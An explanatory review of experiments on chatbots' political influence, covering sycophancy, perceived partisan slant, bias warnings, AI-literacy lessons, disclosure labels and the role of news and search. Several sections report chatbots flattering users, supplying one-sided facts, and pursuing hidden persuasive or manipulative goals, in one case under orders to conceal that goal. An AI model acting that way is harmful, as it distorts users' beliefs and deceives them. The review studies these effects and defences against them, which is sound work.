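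In the five-day study, the personalised chatbots did no better than the control on closeness, competence or usefulness. After the first session, people were less inclined to take their advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know you too soon. On the first day, however, the memory group's chatbot had instructions to personalise but no memories yet.

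The researchers also tested over-reliance directly. Participants had to list alternative uses for a household item, and the AI suggested some that were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group did accept more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and was not corrected for the number of tests.

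*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, found that neither tailoring a chatbot's answers to the user nor making its tone warmer influenced people through their trust in it. It also found that people who gave themselves high ratings for AI literacy trusted the chatbot's competence less but relied on it more.

Personalisation may affect what a chatbot writes more than how far people trust it. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test run from October 31 to November 3, 2026, on the ChatGPT accounts of 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each account the same election questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told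 whether memory had been on.

With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. These results are preliminary. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The tilt seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. A user who sees only the answers she receives is unlikely to notice it.

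### Agreement

Answers that favour the user's side are a mild political form of sycophancy. Chatbots often agree with their users on other matters too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

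Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was instructed to affirm their view, instructed to question it, or given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

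The agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones did the opposite. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, even though both were following instructions to take a side. Participants therefore noticed the slant mainly when it went against them. They also preferred the agreeable chatbots when they had a choice.

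The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to compare agreeable chatbots that supplied facts supporting the user's view with ones that only validated it. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain users' views were, and validation for most of their enjoyment. This fits the ranked-choice experiment, where slanted information mattered more than a flattering tone. A chatbot that doesn't compliment a voter can still leave her overconfident if it gives her only the evidence for her side.

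*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a careful reasoner can fall for this. Someone who weighs evidence properly updates her belief by this rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose a voter puts the odds that a tax cut created jobs at 1 to 1. She asks a chatbot for examples and gets five towns where employment rose. If she treats the towns as typical, and each example is twice as likely to turn up if the tax cut worked, her odds double five times to 32 to 1, which makes her 97 percent sure. But if the chatbot picked the towns to fit its guess about her view, it would have found five either way, so she was wrong to treat them as typical and her odds should stay at 1 to 1.

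The researchers tested this with a puzzle in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary GPT chatbot had the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Among participants who instead saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent discovered it, nearly five times the share among those with the ordinary chatbot. Unlike the chatbot's examples, the random sequences contradicted people's wrong guesses.

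Chatbots can also make opinions more moderate. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue with 1,035 participants against their most polarised views. The participants' positions on those issues became less polarised. But if people choose chatbots that agree with them and consider challenging ones biased, few will seek out such conversations.

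### Seeing a slant when asked to look

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed Americans the answers side by side, without the models' names, and asked which way each answer leaned. They collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

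*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which people on average couldn't tell from neutral. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round with models from the summer of 2025, in which Grok was perceived as the furthest left, although its owner advertises it as an alternative to "woke" AI. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models.

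People can therefore recognise a slant that favours their own side, at least when a researcher asks them to look for one and gives them two answers to compare. In the budget and policy tasks, where people saw no second answer, nearly half missed a much stronger slant. The ratings also measure perceived bias rather than accuracy, and Hall acknowledges that an answer that looks neutral may be wrong and a correct one may look biased.

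When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and trusted them more. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans want neutral answers rather than sycophantic ones. Rathje and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this, but their participants also thought a chatbot's answers were unbiased when it agreed with them. People may sincerely prefer neutrality and still mistake agreement for it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's models wrote one answer for everybody, so the study can't show how people would rate answers fitted to their own views.

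### Fact-checkers from both sides

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, Jiangen He, Benjamin Horne and Dorit Nevo tested whether people accept corrections from a chatbot on the other political side. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used a left-leaning chatbot for four headlines and a right-leaning one for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two chatbots and used it for all eight headlines.

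The researchers listed some of the outlets each chatbot would search, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and the citations had blue or red badges. Most people correctly recognised which way each chatbot leaned, even though the researchers didn't label them left or right.

The table shows the average change in trust in a headline after the conversation.

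| Headline and verdict | Assigned chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Many people failed to catch the chatbots' wrong verdicts. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were more resistant when a chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because some of those headlines sounded implausible. People could have opened the articles the chatbot cited, but those articles may have supported its mistake. The chatbots were right about 80 to 91 percent of the time, so following them usually led people to the right answer. The errors may also have involved the headlines that were hardest to judge.

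Whether the chatbot matched the participant's politics made little difference. The clearest exception came in the first experiment. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a headline that favoured the other side, trust rose less if the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant. He, Horne and Nevo found no such pattern for false headlines. The chatbots had instructions to cite professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, and they mostly reached correct verdicts whichever way they leaned, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice if an opposing chatbot slanted its verdicts.

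Politics mattered much more when people chose which chatbot to use. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8 percent of liberals and 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People mostly chose the chatbot whose side they trusted, but once they had asked either one, they believed it. If that holds outside experiments, most users will rarely use a chatbot they have reason to discount.

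### Calling ChatGPT an opponent

Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested discounting more directly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed one such belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

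Before the conversation, participants randomly got one of four treatments:

- One group saw only a waiting screen.
- Another read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and that they are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth."
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a right-wing one.
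- The fourth group read the same text with details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23 and 28 percent. The margin of error for the 28 percent figure runs from 16 to 40 percent. The share of people who gave up the belief altogether dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The general warning had no detectable effect.

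DiGiuseppe and Robison report the effects on their other measures in standard deviations. People who had read the longer warning rated ChatGPT as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than unwarned people did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average warned person's rating was lower than those of about 62 percent of the unwarned group, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect. Willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again was 0.20 standard deviations lower in the warned group, and support for politicians using AI to research policy was 0.24 lower. General trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information was only 0.10 lower, which puts the average warned person below about 54 percent of the unwarned group.

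*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) summarizes earlier research suggesting that trust grows slowly and erodes quickly. In the warning experiment, a single message accusing the chatbot of bias reduced its influence in the conversation much more clearly than it reduced trust in chatbots generally. That may be sensible, because a bias against one's party is a reason to doubt ChatGPT on taxes but not on everything else. People who trusted AI before the experiment reacted to the warnings about as much as those who didn't, so their trust was not unconditional.

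Still, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained after the strongest warning. The fact-checking chatbots lost even less of their influence when they seemed to be on the other side. Those participants hadn't been told that the chatbot was biased against them, and they were asking whether a headline was true rather than hearing a case against their own opinion. People who were explicitly told of a bias and heard an argument they didn't want to hear had both a reason and a motive to resist.

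### Vigilance or partisan rejection

The 28 percent can be read as vigilance, because people who learned that a source might be working against them gave its arguments less weight without rejecting them all. They also kept engaging with the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but they weren't detectably more dismissive. The effect also wasn't confined to strong partisans or to people who disliked the other party most.

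But most economists accept the arguments that people resisted, so resisting them left more participants with a mistaken belief. The warnings changed ChatGPT's reputation but not its reliability, since the model had the same instructions in every group. Republicans and Democrats also reacted to opposite accusations against the same chatbot, which can't have been biased against both parties overall.

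Two further results suggest that people rejected ChatGPT's arguments for partisan reasons. First, they ignored the general warning, although someone who cares mainly about accuracy should take some notice of a possible bias in any direction. That warning was mild, though, and mentioned efforts to correct the problem. The second result is stronger evidence: the partisan warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. A Republican who believes in rent control and has read that ChatGPT leans left should find its case against rent control more believable, because the policy is more popular on the left and ChatGPT is arguing against its supposed bias. People seem to have discounted the source as a whole instead of asking which of its arguments the bias would affect.

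Participants had only three short rounds, and many may not have known which party an economist's argument favours, so some caution was reasonable. To distinguish vigilance from blanket rejection, researchers would have to make the chatbot right in some conversations and wrong in others, then test whether a warning helps people reject the errors without also rejecting the truths. He, Horne and Nevo's experiment hints that people may struggle to do this, because distrust of a politically distant chatbot made them slower to accept true headlines they didn't like.

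In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, accusing the chatbot of siding with the other party reduced people's trust in it. A politician can make that accusation even if the chatbot is accurate, and a slanted chatbot that agrees with its users may never be accused.

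## Whether AI literacy and warnings reduce influence

Accusing ChatGPT of partisanship made it less persuasive, but it also left more people holding beliefs that most economists reject. Many researchers, teachers and regulators hope to protect people in a less partisan way, by teaching them more about AI or reminding them to be careful. They often use "literacy" for three things that work differently and have different evidence behind them.

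General digital literacy is skill in judging anything found online, so someone who has it might check a surprising claim on other sites before believing it. Knowledge of how AI works could help people spot omissions. A voter who knows that a company can give its chatbot hidden instructions has a reason to ask what an answer about a tax plan leaves out. A warning shown when people use a chatbot teaches them very little, but it tells them to doubt the chatbot just before they read its answers, when they are most likely to remember the advice.

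### Discernment and blanket distrust

Discernment is a better measure of an AI literacy lesson's success than reduced influence alone. It means that false or one-sided answers influence people less, while accurate and balanced ones influence them as much as before. A lesson that made people ignore chatbots altogether would protect them from slanted answers, but they would lose the good answers too.

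The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. Each number shows how far a conversation moves people's opinions towards the chatbot's answer, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Accurate, balanced answers | One-sided answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lesson A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Lesson B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both lessons halve the influence of one-sided answers, so they would look equally good in an experiment that used only a one-sided chatbot. But lesson B produces blanket distrust rather than the discernment that lesson A produces, so it also reduces the influence of accurate answers. If eight answers in ten are accurate, over ten conversations lesson B reduces bad influence by 10 points (2 × 5) and good influence by 40 points (8 × 5). Most experiments on warnings about persuasive chatbots have measured only the influence of one-sided answers.

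### A four-sentence warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran the most direct test of a warning about political persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two preregistered experiments, 3,208 Americans gave an opinion, talked with a chatbot instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, a random share read four sentences about large language models. These explained that the models can sound confident but "aren't always accurate or balanced," can have motives other than accuracy, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate," and may emphasise one side of an issue.

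In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The outcome measure combined four opinion questions with a choice between giving $100 to an organisation that opposes gentrification or to one that promotes zoning reform. People who had read the warning were 1.8 points less persuaded on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 subjects, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift in their opinions by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A longer warning that also disclosed which side the chatbot would argue reduced the shift by 3.5 points.

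Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1 percent, with an uncertainty range of 36.8 to 59.5 percent. But "about half" is a rough figure, because the size of the reduction depends on how they average the results. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.06, while unwarned people moved by 8.42 on average, which implies a cut of only about a quarter. The two calculations don't necessarily conflict, because they weight the experiments and topics differently and the 8.42 is very uncertain (it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 16).

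Disclosing the chatbot's side added almost nothing. This suggests that warned people may have discounted everything the chatbot wrote rather than looked for what it left out, since knowing its side should have helped them look. But most people could probably tell which side it was on after its first message, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference.

The researchers measured opinions right after the conversation, so it is unknown whether the protection lasts until the next day, let alone until an election. They also didn't test whether the warning weakens belief in accurate information. The warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in generative AI, which the researchers see as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. But people can largely keep their general trust in AI and still reject good arguments in a particular conversation,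 as they did after the partisan warnings in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

### Labels that only identify the AI

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to an AI. This disclosure could reduce influence if people gave less weight to arguments they knew came from an AI.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Although 92 percent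 of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how much support rose. The increases with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 2 points. The word "expert" in the AI label may have offset any distrust of AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations and added a more informative disclosure. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

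| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

In the second group, 97.8 percent of people remembered the label, so few had overlooked it. It probably failed because it gave them no new information. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5 percent of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. People who had read the instructions did learn something new, which was the chatbot's purpose. They said they had argued back more in their heads, and they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

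Like Orchinik and Rand's warning, this experiment suggests that people become more resistant when they learn someone may be trying to persuade them. That could explain why the general warning in the ChatGPT experiment had no detectable effect, since it didn't mention that anyone might use a chatbot to change people's minds.

In one experiment that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews, people judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. But as Gallegos and colleagues point out, such ratings don't reliably show how much a text changes people's views. Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found in two experiments with 4,976 people that an "AI-generated" label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. In a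 study of science posts that The Debrief describes, labels raised belief in false posts and lowered it in true ones.

Labels affect images differently from written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they illustrated by 0.21 to 0.25 SD. A photograph of an event is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made it removes the evidence. The quality of a written argument, such as one for importing cheaper medicines, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

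### Warnings that fail, and warnings during the conversation

Warnings don't always work, even when they mention bias. In experiments on biased writing assistants, people's opinions shifted just as far when they were told about the bias. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, had expected the warning to help because similar ones have worked against misinformation. She told Dolan that people may need a warning next to each biased suggestion.

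In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards particular books, and only 22.3 percent of people whose chatbot was actively trying to persuade them reported any bias. Labels modelled on those in online shops seemed to do too little. Even after the researchers explained the manipulation, the share of people who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. A warning may come too late once someone has made a choice, which is a reason to give it before the conversation.

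Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that warns users during the conversation, as Williams-Ceci suggests. It flags manipulative replies, highlights the wording, and explains the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. In an experiment with 488 people who asked a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal for everyday advice, those who used the interface shifted 78 percent less towards that goal than those without it. They also rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical.

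The reduction is larger than in the political experiments, but the comparison is loose because the subjects, chatbots and tactics all differed. The interface detects emotional and social pressure, such as flattery or guilt, so it may miss a political answer that is slanted only because it leaves out facts. The experiment used only manipulative chatbots, so it can't show whether a false alarm would make people dismiss an honest one. In early interviews, people ignored a side panel that listed every tactic detected so far because it had too much information, so more detail doesn't necessarily give more protection.

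Discernment is easier to measure when questions have correct answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the first of three experiments, people told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time were less likely to follow its bad advice than people told that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about error and bias also helped. But in the last experiment, warned people still made more mistakes than people who had no AI, even though the task was easy enough to do alone. Similarly, a voter who consults a slanted chatbot could end up worse informed than if she hadn't asked, even if she has been warned.

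Some evidence suggests that a warning can work selectively. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning about AI errors made people rate false AI-written content as less accurate without significantly changing their ratings of genuine content. This finding concerns factual errors rather than one-sided political arguments, which may contain no error to notice.

### Why knowing about AI may not be what protects people

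People who know more about AI sometimes seem harder to influence. Fisher and colleagues found weak evidence of this among people who used slanted chatbots. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports that people with higher AI literacy checked answers more and were less likely to suspend their critical judgment, but cautions that this doesn't show that literacy caused the difference.

Scepticism may lead people both to read more about AI's failures and to resist persuasion from any source. Teaching the same facts to more trusting people might therefore change nothing. Differences in education and age can similarly make knowledge about AI seem to reduce its influence when it doesn't. Many studies also ask people to rate their own knowledge, which partly measures confidence.

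*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) concludes from earlier research that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may over-rely on it. A course that mainly made people comfortable with chatbots could therefore lead them to rely on chatbots more.

### Lessons in how AI works

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 American adults to one of two lessons. Half played a game, with short explanations, in which they acted as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the reply that would earn the higher reward. The other half watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated reason, or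 recommended certain hotels.

Compared with the video, the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, for example, that reduction would mean about 37 percent of those who played the game were. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction in the odds to a reduction of about two-thirds. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount after the game and the video, so a loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

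The results on discernment are mixed. Players were less likely to agree to pay any of the three chatbots, including the one raising money for a real charity. But those who agreed gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that gave no reason ($43 against $61). These averages exclude everyone who refused and come from small groups. The game also contained examples of manipulation and had players write persuasive messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons about AI training from the effect of those about persuasion.

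A health trial comes closer to teaching people when to trust a chatbot and when not to. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, studied 592 Australians without a university education who had used ChatGPT. Some saw a short animation or a set of images explaining which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, willingness to ask risky questions, such as how to interpret a blood test result, averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Willingness to ask safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, stayed at about 3.9 in every group.

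A similar lesson for voters could encourage them to ask a chatbot what a ballot measure would do but not how to vote on it. In the health trial, people's general trust in ChatGPT fell, but they didn't avoid it altogether. However, the researchers asked only what people intended to do, and no participant had to judge an actual answer.

### Checking claims and recognising tactics

Digital-literacy teaching is older than chatbots, and researchers have tested it mostly on headlines and social media posts. In *Unbundling Digital Media Literacy Tips*, Guess, McGregor and colleagues note promising evidence that short tips help people tell true headlines from false ones. But most studies test whole bundles of tips, so they don't show which tips work. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) says that general programmes that teach people to check sources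 and compare sites have had limited effectiveness. It adds that training people to spot AI-generated images often makes them doubt real ones too.

Another approach, called inoculation or prebunking, teaches people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. In five other studies, it helped people identify emotional manipulation, but they judged truth better only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Nearly all this research used fixed texts, whereas in a conversation helpful and manipulative replies can alternate, and the user has to respond to each one as it arrives.

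Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, directly measured how well people tell true claims from false ones. They identified the persuasion strategies used in 214,646 fact-checked claims, then taught those strategies to some of 749 American adults. The full lesson included a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Each person rated 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7 for how believable they were. AI had written the false claims.

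Discernment here is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. The full lesson raised it by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, but this increase wasn't statistically significant. On claims about unfamiliar subjects, the lesson raised discernment by a statistically significant 0.42 points. Belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the lesson, so the lesson didn't produce blanket distrust. The improvement on unfamiliar subjects is relevant to ballot measures and judicial races. But people in this experiment judged single claims, and no chatbot tried to change their minds.

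### What this means for education programmes

The case for large literacy programmes is that lessons could last longer than warnings. *Why we believe chatbots* describes literacy as the slowest defence to build but the most durable, and suggests the AILit framework from the European Commission and the OECD as a basis for teaching. The claim about durability is mostly a prediction. In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026) note that information on the longer-term effects of even traditional media-literacy teaching is limited.

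Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for training teachers in AI comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. These measures can't show that learning changes what people do. The researchers trained 87 educators, who then built their own chatbots, and found that the way the educators tested the chatbots didn't match how people used them.

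Fan and colleagues' game, which they describe as one of the first experiments on whether AI literacy reduces AI persuasion, was small and didn't cover politics. The evidence therefore supports randomised trials of political AI lessons in schools and adult courses, with a follow-up months later, more than a national programme to protect elections. The benefit to elections would probably also be small. Even if a lesson permanently halved chatbots' influence on everyone, the upper estimate of chatbots' effect on the gap between two candidates would fall from 1.3 points to about 0.65. Programmes may still be worth their cost for other reasons, such as helping people with health questions or schoolwork.

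Warnings about persuasion have better evidence and cost almost nothing, but someone has to show them to people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want campaigns to disclose what they instruct their chatbots to do, under rules that auditors can enforce, because a campaign could otherwise publish a misleading account. They expect these disclosures to become less effective as people get used to them. A company that secretly slants its chatbot has no reason to disclose it. Orchinik and Rand's general warning avoids that problem, because an election office or a newspaper could publish it without knowing whether a particular chatbot is slanted. But people would then read the warning well before they opened a chatbot, and the experiments tested it only immediately before a conversation.

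## What independent news adds as a check

Independent news, meaning reporting that no government, party or chatbot company controls, might limit over-reliance on chatbots without users needing lessons or warnings. It could offer people a competing account when a chatbot's answer is one-sided, give them somewhere to check the answer, or supply the articles that chatbots draw on. Researchers have studied parts of each process, but they mostly haven't measured how news affects a chatbot's influence.

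### Hearing the other side

A slanted chatbot has the most influence on people who have no other source on a subject. Few voters depend on chatbots alone for national politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults in the days after the July 2024 general election. Over the previous four weeks, 54 percent had used television to find out about politics, 36 percent social media, 27 percent newspapers and only 9 percent chatbots.

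In experiments published in 2007, political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that competition between opposing arguments changes their influence but doesn't remove it, and that an argument's strength matters more than how often people hear it. In later work they found that when days or weeks separate two messages, most people give more weight to the recent one. A newspaper's account may therefore offset a chatbot's if it is about as convincing and the voter reads it afterwards. It will do less for a voter who reads it weeks before asking a chatbot while filling out her ballot.

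The conspiracy-theory experiment by Costello and colleagues comes closest to testing this with a chatbot, because a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. But the researchers gave the correction to the people who needed it. A newspaper reaches only its readers, and it can't answer a claim that a chatbot made in a private conversation.

News might also help by teaching people about a subject before they encounter slanted information on it. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, participants who already knew about the voting system were better at resisting the slanted information. But they may have differed from the others in other ways, such as interest in politics.

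The persuasion experiments that followed people for weeks also offer a little evidence on whether news counters chatbots' influence. In the American election experiment, about two-thirds of the chatbots' effect had faded after a month. This could be because people kept seeing the other side's arguments in the news, or because they forgot the conversation. Sources that might contradict a chatbot are scarcest for judicial races and ballot measures, where voters more often ask chatbots for help.

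### Somewhere to check

In *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, Reed (2026) reports that seven in ten American adults say they get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or find out whether it is true. But Eddy reports that 77 percent of adults saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, including 59 percent who saw them often or extremely often, up from 45 percent in 2025. Someone who leaves a chatbot to check its answer may therefore read a second AI-written answer before reaching a news site.

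Lieb describes a Pew study of the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. The researchers ran the same searches again in April, and about 18 percent produced an AI summary.

| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | |
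| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People followed a link on about 9 of every 100 visits to a page with a summary, compared with 15 of every 100 visits to a page without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google produced one for 60 percent of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why" but for only 8 percent of searches of one or two words. A person who types a company's name usually wants its website, while a person who asks a question may need only a short answer. To isolate the effect of the summaries, researchers would have to hide them from a random half of users.

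The records also cover searches on every subject. People may click more when the question is about their vote, or less if politics bores them. Still, people rarely clicked on cited sources, so putting links under an answer doesn't make people read them. Even without a summary, most searches didn't lead to a click on a result.

Complete faith in the summaries doesn't seem to be why people skip the links. Eddy reports that 58 percent of people who had seen a summary told Pew in 2026 that they had at least some trust in the information, but only 7 percent trusted it a lot. In Morning Consult's *Americans Can’t Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), one in ten adults said they read only the summary and never scroll down to the results.

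In 2025, Republicans and Democrats trusted AI search summaries at nearly the same rate. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats had some trust in them. This shared trust would be useful if the summaries were fair, because both sides would accept the same facts, but it also means that slanted summaries would meet little partisan resistance.

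Readers who do click on a source may find that it doesn't support the claim. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found this problem with about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that a summary sometimes combines several pages. A reader who notices the mismatch has reason to doubt the answer, but still has to look for the evidence elsewhere.

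### Chatbots against web search

All this matters less if people who use a search engine end up no better informed than people who ask a chatbot. In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 32 percent of chatbot users said they had asked one for information on current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters.

The researchers describe this as information relevant to people's electoral choice, but the question covered any current affairs or political issue in Britain, which is much broader than Pew's question about the American midterms, to which 8 percent said yes. The figure is also higher than the 9 percent who named chatbots in a list of their sources, so some people probably use a chatbot for politics without thinking of it as a source of political information.

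Of the users who had asked chatbots about politics, 87 percent rated the answers as more accurate than inaccurate, and 62 percent thought the chatbots were politically neutral. They split almost evenly on whether the answers had influenced their perspective, with 47 percent agreeing. These figures reflect users' impressions and don't measure how accurate or influential the answers were.

For a better test, Luettgau and colleagues recruited another 1,147 British adults and randomly assigned them to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Participants rated 16 statements, half of them true, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person then researched two of the four subjects and rated the statements again. The two they hadn't researched served as a comparison, since answers can change just because people see a question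 twice.

Researching the statements increased people's belief in the true ones and reduced their belief in the false ones, about equally whether they used a chatbot or search. This is good evidence against the fear that asking a chatbot about politics leaves people more misinformed than looking things up themselves. Chatbot users also took less time, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for people who searched.

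The study is weaker evidence that chatbots and search are equally good. In its statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided before the analysis to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible. Showing that the real difference was negligible would require the whole range to lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but it extends beyond both ends. The chatbots could have improved knowledge by anywhere from about a third less than search did to about half more.

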